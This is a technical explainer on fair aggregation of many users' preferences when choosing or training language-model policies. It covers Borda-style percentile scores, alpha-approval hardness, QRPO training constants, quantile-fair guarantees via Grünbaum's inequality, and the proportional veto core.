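The coin flip gives both users a return of 0.5. When c is 0.4, 0.5 lies on the concave part of both curves, so compromising between A and B helps. When c is 0.6, 0.5 lies on the convex part. Either user would then gain more from an increase in return than the other would lose from an equal decrease, so the coin flip scores worse than always choosing A or always choosing B. With many users, an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps can get stuck at one that serves some users well and neglects others, even if a better policy exists.

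In 2024, Alamdari and colleagues left open exactly how hard the problem is, but they suspected that it is NP-hard. If it is, an algorithm that solved every instance efficiently could also be used to solve a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Maximizing a sum of general S-shaped functions over a convex set is known to be NP-hard.

The difficulty disappears if the best policy gives every user at least their most common return. The developer can then restrict the search to such policies, where every curve is concave, so any local maximum is global. Alamdari and colleagues first used a linear program in their experiments to check that such policies existed, then approximated each concave curve with straight segments, which made the whole problem a linear program.

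A drawback of this shortcut is that the existence of such policies does not prove that one of them has the highest total. The restriction also excludes policies that sacrifice some users to benefit others, which may make the Borda count look fairer than it otherwise would.

For the general case, Alamdari and colleagues propose a mixed-integer program. They rescale each user's returns to run from 0 to 1 and divide this range into steps of size ε. Each user has one variable per step, which must be 0 or 1 and can be 1 only if the policy's return for that user reaches the step. The program adds up the increase in F_i over every step reached, which amounts to rounding each user's return down to the nearest step. With 10 users and steps of 0.01, there are 1,000 such variables. Solvers often handle programs of this size, but the worst-case running time grows exponentially.

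Rounding can cause a larger loss than the step size suggests. With 1,000 outputs whose rewards are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the returns of random policies have a standard deviation of about 0.009, so a step of 0.01 near the average covers about 40 percentile points. Spacing the steps evenly by percentile instead would limit the loss to one interval per user.

If these methods are too slow, a developer can instead use a policy that guarantees every user a percentile of at least q, since its total percentile across users is at least q times the maximum.

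### Counting satisfied users

A developer can also choose a threshold α and count the users whose percentile is at least α, instead of adding up percentiles. Alamdari and colleagues call this rule α-approval. It is easy to explain, but it ignores how far each user is above or below the threshold. Suppose one policy gives five users percentiles of 0.91, 0.91, 0.91, 0.05 and 0.05, and another gives all five 0.89. The first policy wins by three approvals to none if α = 0.9, but the second wins by five to three if α = 0.8.

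The difficulty of finding the winning policy also depends on α. Up to α = 1/e, or about 0.37, some policy always satisfies every user, and a linear program can find it once the developer knows what return each user needs to reach the threshold. Above 7/8, the problem is NP-hard. At α = 1, where users approve only policies that are optimal for them, no efficient algorithm can guarantee appreciably more than 1/√n of the maximum number of approvals unless P = NP. These results do not establish how hard the problem is between 1/e and 7/8.

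The proof for thresholds above 7/8 starts from MAX-2SAT, a known NP-hard problem. Given a list of conditions such as "x₁ or x₂ is true", the task is to satisfy as many as possible. Alamdari and colleagues turn each variable into a state with two actions, "true" and "false", so a policy sets the probability that each variable is true. Each condition becomes three users, one for each way of satisfying it. For the condition above, one user wants both variables true, one wants only x₁ true, and one wants only x₂ true.

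A user's return v is the sum of the probabilities of their two desired actions, so it lies between 0 and 2. For v of at least 1, the user's percentile is 1 − (2 − v)²/2, which equals 7/8 at v = 1.5. A user whose threshold is above 7/8 therefore approves only if v exceeds 1.5, which requires both probabilities to exceed ½. Any two of the three users disagree about at least one variable, so at most one of them can approve. If one does approve, rounding each probability to 0 or 1 gives truth values that satisfy the condition. The largest number of approvals therefore equals the largest number of conditions that can be true together.

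This rule needs a much smaller mixed-integer program than the Borda count, with just one yes-or-no variable per user. With 10 users, a developer could solve a separate linear program for each of the 1,024 possible sets of satisfied users. That would be infeasible with 100 users, but a good solver may not need to examine every set.

### Training a language model on one user's percentiles

To put percentile scores to use, a developer can train the language model to produce high-scoring outputs. KL-regularized training maximizes the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π_ref. For a score s(x, y), the best policy is

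π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(s(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The normalizing constant Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It equals the average of exp(s(x, y)/β) over outputs drawn from the starting model. A smaller β allows the model to change more.

This formula softens even a strict majority rule. In the example with 51 percent for A and 49 percent for B, the average percentiles differ by only 0.01. If the starting model produces both equally often, training with β = 0.1 raises the probability of A to 52.5 percent. With β = 0.01, it rises to 73 percent.

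Taking logarithms of the formula gives

β · log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = s(x, y) − β · log Z(x)

Matrenok and colleagues use this equation in their training method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO). For each training output, QRPO calculates the right side as a target and adjusts the model to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. An output should become more likely if its score is above the threshold β · log Z(x) and less likely if it is below.

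The method needs Z(x), which is very hard to estimate from raw rewards because rare outputs with high rewards dominate the average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that, for normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, a reasonable estimate would take about 10^40 samples per prompt.

Percentile ranks remove the problem when there is one user and the starting model is the reference distribution. The scores of outputs from the starting model are then uniform between 0 and 1, apart from ties, so

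Z = ∫ e^(u/β) du from 0 to 1 = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

This constant is the same for every prompt and doesn't need to be estimated. At β = 0.1 the threshold is 0.77, so only outputs in the top 23 percent of the reference become more likely. At β = 0.01 the threshold is 0.95.

### Why the constant changes with several users

The average of several users' percentiles is generally not uniformly distributed. If two users have exactly opposite tastes, an output at the 90th percentile for one is at the 10th for the other, so every output has an average percentile of 50.

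With β = 0.5, the constant for two users can be calculated directly in three cases:

- If the users agree fully, the average is uniform and Z = 0.5 · (e² − 1) = 3.195.
- If their ranks are independent, Z is the product of two equal integrals, one for each user, and equals (e − 1)² = 2.953.
- If they are opposed, every output scores 0.5 and Z = e = 2.718.

The corresponding thresholds are 0.58, 0.54 and 0.50. With β = 0.1, they are 0.77, 0.68 and 0.50.

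For any number of users, the constant Z lies between exp(½/β), its value for opposition, and β(e^(1/β) − 1), its value for full agreement. The upper bound holds because the exponential function is convex, so exp(A/β) is at most the average of the users' values of exp(F_i/β). The lower bound also follows from convexity, because the average percentile A has mean ½ over the reference. Where Z falls in this range depends on how much users agree about the prompt, so no single constant works for all prompts.

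Using the one-user constant can cause large errors. Suppose 100 users have independent ranks and β = 0.1. The correct threshold is 0.504, but the one-user formula gives 0.77. The average percentiles of reference outputs have a standard deviation of 0.029, so almost none of them would reach 0.77. Each output's target probability would be about 7 percent of the correct value. The model could not meet all these targets because its probabilities must add up to 1, and training would push probability toward outputs that are not in the training data. Matrenok and colleagues warn that such uncontrolled shifts can worsen a model's performance.

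### Ways to correct the training

The most direct correction is to estimate Z(x) from the reference outputs. The developer computes the average percentile A_j of each of the m reference outputs and takes

Ẑ(x) = [exp(A_1/β) + … + exp(A_m/β)] / m

This is far easier than estimating the constant for raw rewards, because percentiles cannot exceed 1. With m = 100 and β = 0.1, the standard error of the threshold is about 0.02 if all users agree and about 0.003 if 100 users have independent ranks. Both are smaller than the 0.05 standard error of one user's rank near the middle. But the one or three reference outputs per prompt that Matrenok and colleagues used for their main results would be too few to estimate the constant.

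When many users have largely unrelated tastes, their average percentile is approximately normal over the reference outputs. The threshold is then about ½ + v/(2β), where v is the variance of the average percentile for that prompt. In the example with 100 users, this formula gives the correct 0.504. The formula fails when users agree. For identical users and β = 0.1, it gives 0.92 instead of 0.77.

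Alternatively, the developer can replace each output's average percentile with a new score, the share of reference outputs whose average percentile is no higher. This score is uniform again if ties are negligible, so the one-user constant applies to every prompt. The order of the outputs stays the same. Matrenok and colleagues show that QRPO's best policy behaves roughly like drawing 1/β + 1 outputs and keeping the best one. With β = 0.1 and the new score, the trained model would behave roughly as if it drew 11 outputs and kept the one with the highest average percentile.

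Ranking again discards how much users agree. With 100 independent users, an output one standard deviation above the mean has an average percentile of 0.53. Ranking again raises this to 0.84, the same score as an output at every user's 84th percentile on a prompt where they all agree. At β = 0.1, training on the new score would double the output's probability, whereas training on the average would raise it by 28 percent. The model would therefore change as much on prompts that divide users as on prompts where they agree. Small differences in the average, which may come from errors in the reward models, would also have a much larger effect.

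Training on the average without ranking it again may change the model too little for some purposes. In the same example, the best policy at β = 0.1 has a mean average percentile of only 0.508, compared with 0.90 when all users agree. This is an advantage if the model should stay close to the starting model when users disagree. Otherwise, the developer can lower β, but this also makes the model change more on prompts where users agree.

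A developer can also avoid the constant by training on pairs of outputs for the same prompt. Subtracting one output's equation from the other's cancels Z(x) and leaves the difference between their average percentiles. REBEL, an existing training method, does this with reward differences. In tests by Matrenok and colleagues, QRPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.7 to 10.3 percentage points higher than REBEL's across both models and both chat datasets. However, REBEL used raw rewards, so some of the gap may come from QRPO's use of percentiles rather than its training on single outputs.

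These tests involved a single reward model. Neither the tests nor the simulations by Alamdari and colleagues show how well a language model would learn from percentiles averaged across many users, or which of these corrections would work best.

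## Guaranteeing every user a minimum percentile

The policy with the highest average percentile can leave some users near zero if other users gain enough to make up for it. A developer who finds this unacceptable can look for a policy that gives every user at least a certain percentile. Alamdari and colleagues call a policy π q-quantile fair if every user i satisfies

vol(O ∩ {x : ⟨x, R_i⟩ ≤ J_i(π)}) ≥ q · vol(O)

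Here O is the occupancy polytope, x is a point in it, and ⟨x, R_i⟩ is user i's expected return from the policy that x represents. The left side is the volume of the policies that the user likes no better than π. Dividing both sides by vol(O) turns the condition into F_i(J_i(π)) ≥ q, which sets a minimum for the user's policy rank. If q is 0.4, every user likes π at least as much as they like 40 percent of all policies.

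The paper also describes such a policy as being among each user's "top q-fraction of policies", which does not match the formula. A policy in a user's top 40 percent has a rank of at least 0.6, but the formula with q = 0.4 only requires a rank of 0.4. Raising q makes the formula harder to satisfy, whereas it would make the top q-fraction easier to get into. The results below all refer to the formula.

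### Quantile fairness began with indivisible goods

*Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (Babichenko, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) proposed guaranteeing everyone a minimum percentile when dividing goods that cannot be split, such as the paintings in an inheritance. Each of n people compares their bundle with a random one that contains each good independently with probability 1/n. A division is q-quantile fair if everyone's bundle is at least as good as the random bundle with probability at least q. The only assumption about preferences is that extra goods never make a bundle worse. The question is whether there is a fixed q for which a q-quantile fair division always exists, regardless of the number of people and goods.

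A guarantee of q = 1/n is always possible. Each person can rule out less than 1/n of all possible divisions as too poor, so n people together cannot rule out every division. But with 100 people, this guarantees only the first percentile.

The percentile that can be guaranteed to everyone also has an upper limit. If n people share only n − 1 valuable goods, at least one person gets none of them. A random bundle contains none of them with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), so this person's percentile cannot exceed that probability. The limit is 1/2 for two people and approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as n grows.

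Babichenko and colleagues get a guarantee that does not shrink as n grows by assuming the Erdős Matching Conjecture, which is still an open problem. It concerns how many different sets of k items can be chosen from a pool of m items if no n of the sets are pairwise disjoint. The conjecture is that one of two collections is always the largest. One contains every set that includes at least one of n − 1 chosen items, and the other contains every set drawn from a fixed group of kn − 1 items.

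The connection comes from treating the items as goods and the sets as bundles that a person would accept. If no division satisfies everyone, there are no n disjoint acceptable bundles, so the conjecture limits how many bundles can be acceptable. A random bundle must then be unacceptable fairly often, so even an unacceptable bundle has a fairly high percentile. For people with identical preferences, this gives a guarantee of 1/(2e), or about 0.18. For people with different preferences, the same guarantee requires a stronger "rainbow" version of the conjecture, with a separate collection of sets for each person.

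Without relying on any unproven conjecture, Babichenko and colleagues prove a guarantee of about 0.14/e, or 0.05, for people who value a bundle at the sum of its goods' values, and 1/e for those who value it only for its best good.

Jain, Mizgerd and Ravichandran (2026), in *Thinned Quantile Shares are Universally Feasible*, raise the guarantee under the rainbow conjecture from 1/(2e) to 1/e, which matches the upper limit. They also prove a result without the conjecture, but it compares each person's bundle with a smaller random bundle, which contains each good with probability c/n, where n is the number of people. Everyone can then get a bundle that has probability e^(−c) of being at least as good as the random one. Their proof works for any number of people if c = 1/250. The guaranteed percentile is then 99.6, but the random bundle contains on average only 1/250 as many goods as an equal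 split would provide.

In 2024, Alamdari and colleagues' guarantee of 1/e for policies was twice the guarantee for goods. The new result makes the two equal, but the guarantee for policies still has the advantage of not depending on a conjecture.

### Policies form a convex set

Policies are easier to handle than goods because a developer can mix them. In a task with one state and three actions, a policy is three probabilities (p_1, p_2, p_3) that add up to 1. The occupancy polytope is then a triangle with one corner for each action, and the policy at its center, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), takes all three actions equally often.

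A user's expected return is p_1 · R_i(1) + p_2 · R_i(2) + p_3 · R_i(3), which is linear in the probabilities. The policies with a given return therefore lie on a straight line across the triangle, with better policies on one side and worse ones on the other.

With more states, a policy's visit frequencies must be nonnegative, add up to 1, and balance, so that the system enters each state as often as it leaves it. If later steps are discounted, the balance includes a term for the starting state. These conditions are all linear, so the polytope has flat sides and contains the line segment between any two of its points. Expected return is still linear in these frequencies, so a flat cut separates the policies that a user likes better than π from those they like less.

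### Why everyone can have at least the 37th percentile

Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives every user a policy rank of at least 1/e. Their proof uses the centroid of the polytope, which is the average of all its points. The centroid lies inside the polytope, so it represents a policy.

For each user, the policies that are no better than the centroid lie on one side of a flat cut through it. Different users have cuts at different angles, but all the cuts pass through the same point. Grünbaum's inequality, a theorem about convex bodies from 1960, guarantees that a flat cut through the centroid of a d-dimensional convex body leaves at least

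(d / (d + 1))^d

of the volume on each side. Every user's rank for the centroid is therefore at least this large.

Let ℓ be the number of state-action pairs. Since the frequencies add up to 1, the polytope has at most ℓ − 1 dimensions. Grünbaum's bound falls as the dimension rises, so putting d = ℓ − 1 gives a guarantee that always holds:

q = ((ℓ − 1) / ℓ)^(ℓ−1)

| State-action pairs (ℓ) | Guaranteed percentile rank |
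|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 = 0.500 |
| 3 | 4/9 ≈ 0.444 |
| 4 | 27/64 ≈ 0.422 |
| 10 | 0.387 |
| 100 | 0.370 |
| Limit | 1/e ≈ 0.368 |

The number of users does not appear in the formula, so the guarantee is the same for ten users as for ten million.

The published proof applies Grünbaum's inequality to the policies that are at least as good as the centroid, although the definition concerns those that are no better. The conclusion still holds because the inequality applies to both sides of the cut.

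A triangle shows where the bound comes from. Its centroid lies two thirds of the way from any corner to the opposite side, so a cut through the centroid parallel to that side leaves a smaller triangle at the corner, with sides 2/3 as long and (2/3)² = 4/9 of the area. In d dimensions, the centroid of a cone lies d/(d + 1) of the way from its tip to its base, so the same cut leaves (d/(d + 1))^d of the volume at the tip.

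The standard proof that no convex body does worse reshapes the body into a cone. It first replaces every slice parallel to the cut with a round slice of equal volume, which leaves the volumes on both sides unchanged. Then it turns the body into a cone whose tip is on the side being measured, again without changing either volume. This moves material toward the tip, so the centroid stays on the cut or moves toward the tip. A parallel cut through the new centroid leaves exactly (d/(d + 1))^d of the total volume on the tip's side, which is at most what the original cut left there.

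### The hardest case is a different dislike for each user

Only cones reach the bound exactly (Tanganelli Castrillón, 2024, *An improved stability result for Grünbaum's inequality*), and they do so when the cut is parallel to the base and the measured side contains the tip (Meyer, Nazarov and colleagues, 2017, *Generalized Grünbaum Inequality*). A triangle is a cone with any of its corners as the tip. The hardest user to satisfy is therefore one whose worse policies all lie near one corner. Such a user dislikes one action and is indifferent among the rest.

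Suppose three users each want to avoid a different action. User i gets a reward of −1 from action i and 0 from the other two, so their expected return is −p_i, where p_i is the probability of action i. Any policy gives at least one action, say action 1, a probability of 1/3 or more. The policies that user 1 likes no better than this one take action 1 at least as often. Within the triangle of all policies, they form a smaller triangle at corner 1, with sides 1 − p_1 times as long. This factor is at most 2/3, so the smaller triangle covers at most 4/9 of the area, and user 1's rank is at most 4/9. No policy can therefore guarantee more than 4/9 to all three users. The same argument with ℓ users and ℓ actions gives ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ−1), so the general guarantee cannot be improved.

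Alamdari and colleagues use a different example, in which each user has a different favorite action that gives them a reward of 1. This example does not show that the bound is tight under their formula. Mixing three actions equally gives each user a rank of 5/9, because the policies that take the user's favorite action at most a third of the time cover 5/9 of the triangle. Their calculation uses 4/9, which is the share of policies that are at least as good. As the number of actions grows, the best guarantee for users with different favorites approaches 1 − 1/e, or 0.63, compared with 0.37 for users with different dislikes.

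Real cases will often be easier than the worst case. Two users can always both have a rank of at least 1/2, however many actions there are, by the same counting argument as for goods. The shape of the polytope also matters. If every state has two actions, and the choice of action doesn't affect which state comes next, the polytope is a box. Any flat cut through the center of a box divides it in half, so the centroid gives every user exactly 1/2.

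### Why the centroid is a poor choice

The centroid depends only on the states, the actions and how one state leads to another, so users get the same policy whatever their rewards are. For a single prompt with 1,000 candidate answers, the centroid picks one at random, so it can pick an answer that everybody hates.

Even when users agree completely, the centroid does not take advantage of it. If all users want the same one of three answers and are indifferent between the other two, always giving that answer gets a rank of 1 from everyone, while the centroid gets 5/9. Alamdari and colleagues make the same criticism and point out that a 0.99-quantile fair policy may exist. They use the centroid only to prove that a guarantee of 1/e is possible, and then search for the policy with the highest guarantee.

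### Finding the policy with the highest minimum

To test whether a minimum q is possible, the developer first finds the return that each user needs to reach it, written F_i⁻¹(q). A policy meets the minimum if its point x satisfies

x ∈ O and ⟨x, R_i⟩ ≥ F_i⁻¹(q) for every user i

All these conditions are linear, so a linear program can determine whether such a policy exists for a given q. Raising q raises every user's required return, so if one value of q is impossible, all higher values are too. The developer can therefore find the highest possible q by binary search, which halves the range of possible values with each test. Ten tests narrow q down to within 0.001.

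For example, suppose three users give three answers these rewards:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| User 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| User 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The search would begin as follows:

| Minimum tested (q) | Return needed by users 1 and 2 | Return needed by user 3 | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.293 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.646 | 0.500 | No |
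| 0.625 | 0.567 | 0.388 | No |

The returns of users 1 and 2 always add up to 1, so they cannot both exceed 0.5, and the search converges on a minimum of 0.5. Many policies reach this minimum, since they only have to give A and C equal probabilities and B a probability of at least 0.293. The centroid is one of them, but it gives user 3 a rank of 0.56, when another of these policies would give user 3 a rank of 1 without lowering anyone else's.

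Alamdari and colleagues therefore add a tie-break, choosing the policy with the largest sum of expected returns among those that reach the minimum. In the example, this policy always gives answer B. The tie-break makes the result Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy is better for one user and at least as good for everyone else. If such a policy existed, it would also reach the minimum and have a larger sum, so the tie-break would have chosen it.

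Using the sum to break ties brings back the problem that users' rewards have no common unit, although it can no longer push anyone below the minimum percentile. Min-max scaling each user's returns, as Alamdari and colleagues do in their analysis, makes the tie-break independent of the original units. Another option is to repeat the search, holding fixed the ranks of users who cannot be raised further and maximizing the lowest rank among the others.

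If every estimated rank is within ε of the true rank, the chosen policy's lowest rank is at most 2ε, plus the search tolerance, below the best possible minimum. One ε comes from possibly missing the best policy and the other from possibly overestimating the chosen policy's ranks. With 100 users and 10,000 random policies, ε is about 0.02, so the shortfall is at most about 0.04, plus the search tolerance.

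### Applying the method to a language model

A language model has far too many possible answers for a linear program, so a developer would have to work with a limited set of candidates for each prompt. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that going beyond thousands of users, states and actions will take better algorithms. Sampling policies is easy when there is only one prompt. The developer draws a random number from an exponential distribution for each candidate and divides each number by their total, which gives the weights of a mixture drawn uniformly from all possible mixtures of the candidates.

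With many candidates, even a modest gain over a random policy gives a user a policy rank near 1, so the minimum may stop distinguishing between good policies. Suppose ten users with unrelated tastes have normally distributed rewards for 1,000 answers. A policy that picks at random from the 50 answers with the highest average standardized reward gives each user about 0.65 standard deviations more than a random answer would. That is enough to make every user's policy rank practically 1. Many other policies would reach the same minimum, so the choice between them would depend on the tie-break.

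The developer must also decide whether to search one prompt at a time or across all prompts. Suppose a system receives two prompts equally often, each with two possible answers. User 1 wants answer A to both, and user 2 wants answer B to both. User 1 values getting the preferred answer at 3 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, while user 2 values it at 1 and 3. If the developer treats each prompt separately, the best minimum percentile is 1/2, which comes from a coin flip on both. A joint search finds the policy that answers the first prompt with A and the second with B. Each user then gets 3 of a possible 4 points and has a policy rank of 5/6, but always gets the answer they don't want on the prompt they care less about.

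### The guarantee depends on randomizing

The proof assumes that the developer can mix actions. Suppose instead that the developer must choose one of n outputs, and that each of n users ranks a different output last. Any choice gives one user their worst output, which has a percentile rank of 1/n among the outputs. Babichenko and colleagues give the example of an unpleasant task that one of n people has to do. By the counting argument, some output always gives every user a percentile rank of at least 1/n, so 1/n is the best general guarantee for a single output.

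The result looks even worse when measured in policy ranks. Always producing the output a user likes least is the worst policy for that user, and if the user likes every other output better, that policy's rank among all policies is 0. So a policy that doesn't randomize can't, in general, guarantee every user a minimum above 0.

| Users and outputs (n) | One output: lowest output rank | One output: lowest policy rank | Equal mix: lowest policy rank |
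|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.444 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.387 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.370 |

The last column assumes that each user is indifferent among the outputs they don't rank last, as in the hardest case above.

Randomizing spreads the bad results among users, so with ten users and ten outputs, the equal mix still gives each user their least favorite output a tenth of the time. The guarantee covers a user's average return over the outputs the system might draw. This suits an assistant that answers many requests, because good and bad draws tend to even out. It offers much less for a one-time decision, such as choosing a single text for everyone. A developer also loses the guarantee by setting a language model to always produce its most likely answer, even if the model's probabilities are quantile fair.

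The guarantee also requires that users judge policies by their expected reward, or at least not object to mixing. Some people would rather get a consistent answer than a different one each time. For a user who cares only about consistency, an equal mix is the worst policy. Grünbaum's inequality then no longer applies, because a flat cut doesn't separate better policies from worse ones. The guarantee also depends on the reference distribution being uniform. For an arbitrary distribution over a d-dimensional space, the general guarantee falls to 1/(d + 1).

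### What the minimum costs in average percentile

A policy's Borda score is the sum of its ranks across all users. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a q-quantile fair policy also has at least q times the highest possible Borda score. With n users, its score is at least qn because each user's rank for it is at least q, and no policy can score above n because no rank exceeds 1. Under the max-quantile policy, every user's rank is at least 1/e, so its Borda score is at least 1/e (about 37 percent) of the best possible, apart from the tolerance of the search.

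The ratio is often higher because the sum can reach n only if one policy is every user's favorite. In the example with answers A, B and C, the ranks of users 1 and 2 always add to 1, so the sum for all three users cannot exceed 2. Always choosing B reaches this maximum, even though the guaranteed minimum is only 0.5.

But the loss can be large when a few users disagree with everyone else. Suppose 99 users prefer answer A to answer B and one user prefers B. With two answers, a user's policy rank equals the probability that the policy gives the answer they prefer. Always choosing A gives a total of 99 and leaves the one user at 0. The max-quantile policy chooses each answer with probability 0.5, so every user gets 0.5 and the total is 50, or 51 percent of the maximum. The policy would be the same if 50 users preferred each answer, because the highest possible minimum depends on which preferences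 are present, not on how many users hold them.

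## Giving groups a veto in proportion to their size

A guaranteed minimum percentile takes no account of how many users share a preference. In 1981, the economist Hervé Moulin proposed that a group making up a share t of the users should be able to veto a share t of the options. One user among 100 can then rule out the 1 percent of options they like least, and 40 users who agree can rule out the 40 percent they like least. The options that no group can veto form the proportional veto core. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-ApprovalVeto*, list wind farm siting and nuclear fuel disposal among the core's applications.

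### When a group can block an output

Moulin's principle applies to a finite list of options. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, extend it to outputs with a reference distribution μ. A group T, with |T| of the n users, blocks output y if there is a set S of outputs such that every member of T prefers every output in S to y, and

μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε

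The slack ε makes blocking harder. With ε = 0 and a finite list of equally likely outputs, this is Moulin's original condition.

Suppose the reference consists of ten equally likely outputs, and four of ten users all prefer the same seven outputs to y. The seven have a mass of 0.7, which exceeds 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the four users can block y. If they agreed on only six, they could not. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) states the same condition in terms of the remaining outputs, which are y itself and every output that at least one member of the group likes less than y. Here, three of the ten outputs remain, and the group can block y because their share, 0.3, is smaller than the group's share of the users, 0.4.

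A single user is a group with share 1/n, so one user blocks y if they prefer more than 1 − 1/n + ε of the reference to it. For any output in the core, the share that user i likes better is therefore at most 1 − 1/n + ε. The percentile rank is 1 minus that share, which gives

F_i(x, y) ≥ 1/n − ε

This holds for every user and every reference distribution if the rank counts ties in full. With ten users and no slack, everyone gets at least the 10th percentile. No method can guarantee every user more than 1/n in general, by the counting argument for single outputs.

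The core also protects groups. If a share t of the users have identical preferences, each of them gets a percentile of at least t − ε. When ε = 0, 30 such users out of 100 each get at least the 30th percentile, while 30 users with nothing in common are each guaranteed only the first. All users together can block an output if they all prefer the same part of the reference to it and that part has a mass above ε.

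As with percentile ranks, the scale of a user's rewards has no effect on blocking.

### Why percentiles alone do not decide

Suppose there are four users and an output c. Users 1 and 2 each prefer 65 percent of the reference to c, and users 3 and 4 like c better than anything else, so the percentile ranks of c are 0.35, 0.35, 1 and 1. Users 1 and 2 make up half the group, so they can block c together if they both prefer the same outputs to it and those outputs make up more than 50 percent of the reference. Either one alone would need more than 75 percent. If users 1 and 2 prefer the same 65 percent, they block c. But their two sets may overlap in as little as 30 percent of the reference, and then they cannot block it. A developer who has stored only the percentile ranks therefore cannot tell whether c is in the core.

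Two users who are equally dissatisfied with an output cannot veto it together if they would rather have different things. This may seem unfair, but Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025) show in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* why the users must share a set of outputs they all prefer. Suppose one user ranks three outputs a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a. Each user can block their last choice, which removes a and c. If users did not need to agree on something better, these two could also block b together, because each prefers some other output to it, and no outputs would be left.

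The common set is unnecessary when users only divide outputs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For that case, Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong find a rule that gives a user's approvals a weight depending on how many outputs the user approves. For every s between 0 and 1, if more than a share 1 − s of the users each approve at least a share s of the outputs, the rule guarantees that at least one of those users approves the winner. No rule can guarantee this to smaller groups in general. Choosing the output with the most approvals guarantees it only to groups larger than a share 1/(1 + s) of the users. If the group's members each approve half of the outputs, the group must then exceed two thirds of all users instead of one half.

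Their work also gives a reason to be careful with reward models that produce many ties. Suppose there are four outputs, a, b, c and d, and three users. The first user approves b and c, the second b and d, and the third c and d. If a developer breaks each user's ties arbitrarily, the users may rank d, c and b last, respectively. Each user then blocks one of those outputs, which leaves only a, the output nobody approves, in the core.

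### Why at least one output survives

Moulin also gave a procedure that always finds a member of the core, in which users take turns striking the options they like least. Chooi and colleagues adapt it to a reference distribution. Each user in turn strikes their least favorite remaining outputs until they have removed a mass of (1 − ε)/n. If the last output has more mass than the user may still strike, the user removes only the allowed amount and the output stays with the rest. After all n users have gone, a mass of ε remains.

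Every surviving output belongs to the core. Suppose that y survives but a group with share t can block it. Then there is a set S of outputs that every member prefers to y, with a mass above 1 − t + ε, which leaves less than t − ε outside S. Because y was always available, no member would have struck an output they preferred to it, so everything the group struck lies outside S. But the group struck a total mass of t(1 − ε), which is at least t − ε and therefore more than the mass outside S. This is a contradiction, so no group can block y.

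This proves that the core has a mass of at least ε for any positive ε. With infinitely many outputs, the core can be empty at ε = 0. Chooi and colleagues give an example in which the outputs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., and every user prefers higher numbers. At ε = 0, all users together can block any output because they prefer the next one, which has some mass. At ε = 0.1, they can block the first three outputs but not the fourth, since the outputs above it have a total mass of 0.0625. The core then has a mass of 0.125.

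The winner can depend on the order in which users strike. *SimultaneousVeto*, which Micha and Kizilkaya describe, avoids this by letting all users wear down their least favorite remaining output at the same speed. When an output is fully worn down, the users striking it move on to their next worst.

The core can be large. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) shows that when many voters rank a fixed list of options at random, the core contains half of the options on average. About 1/m of the voters rank any given option last, where m is the number of options, and they can block it if they make up more than 1/m, so whether they can block it depends on chance. A developer can't shrink the core by giving groups more veto power, because any rule that bases veto power only on group size and always leaves at least one option must keep everything in the proportional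 veto core.

The developer therefore needs a way to choose within the core. Chooi and colleagues suggest taking the core output with the highest Borda score, or average percentile. This can differ from the output with the highest average overall. Suppose ten users rank three equally likely outputs as follows:

| Users | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 3 | A | C | B |
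| 2 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A has the highest average percentile, at 0.57, while B and C have 0.47 each. But the four users who rank A last prefer two thirds of the reference outputs to it. This is more than 0.6, so they block A, and the core consists of B and C.

If the system has to show a ranked list, the same principle can limit how high a disliked output appears. Micha and Kizilkaya multiply a group's share by (m − r + 1)/m for position r, so the group's veto is weaker at lower positions. The four users in the earlier example, whose objection to y covered three of ten outputs, could keep y out of the top three places but not fourth place. Running *SimultaneousVeto* once and listing the outputs in reverse order of elimination produces a ranking that satisfies this condition. The ranking can still place several outputs that a group dislikes near the top, and preventing that requires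 a stronger condition and different algorithms. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) studies the related problem of selecting a fixed number of options without ranking them.

### Applying the veto to policies

In 2024, Chaudhury and colleagues extended the core to a continuous space of options in work on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Alamdari and colleagues apply the result to policies, using the volume of the occupancy polytope as the reference. Each user in turn removes about 1/n of the polytope's original volume, cutting off the remaining policies with the lowest expected return for that user. Each cut is flat, so the remaining set stays convex. The developer then picks the remaining policy with the largest sum of returns, which is also the tie-break in the search for the highest minimum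 percentile.

A developer can approximate the cuts by sampling random policies. With ten users and 500,000 policies, each user in turn removes slightly fewer than 50,000 of the remaining policies. The percentile curves from the search for the highest minimum are not enough to compute the cuts, because they describe the whole polytope and each cut after the first depends on what earlier users removed.

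With two answers, a policy is just the probability p of giving answer A, and the reference spreads p evenly between 0 and 1. If 99 of 100 users prefer A, they block every policy with p below 0.99, because the policies with a higher p have a mass above 0.01. The remaining user blocks every policy with p above 0.99. The only policy in the core at ε = 0 gives A 99 percent of the time. The three rules treat majorities of different sizes as follows:

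| Users who prefer A | Highest average percentile | Highest minimum percentile | Veto core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 100 | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
| 51 of 100 | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.51 |
| 50 of 100 | any p | p = 0.5 | p = 0.5 |

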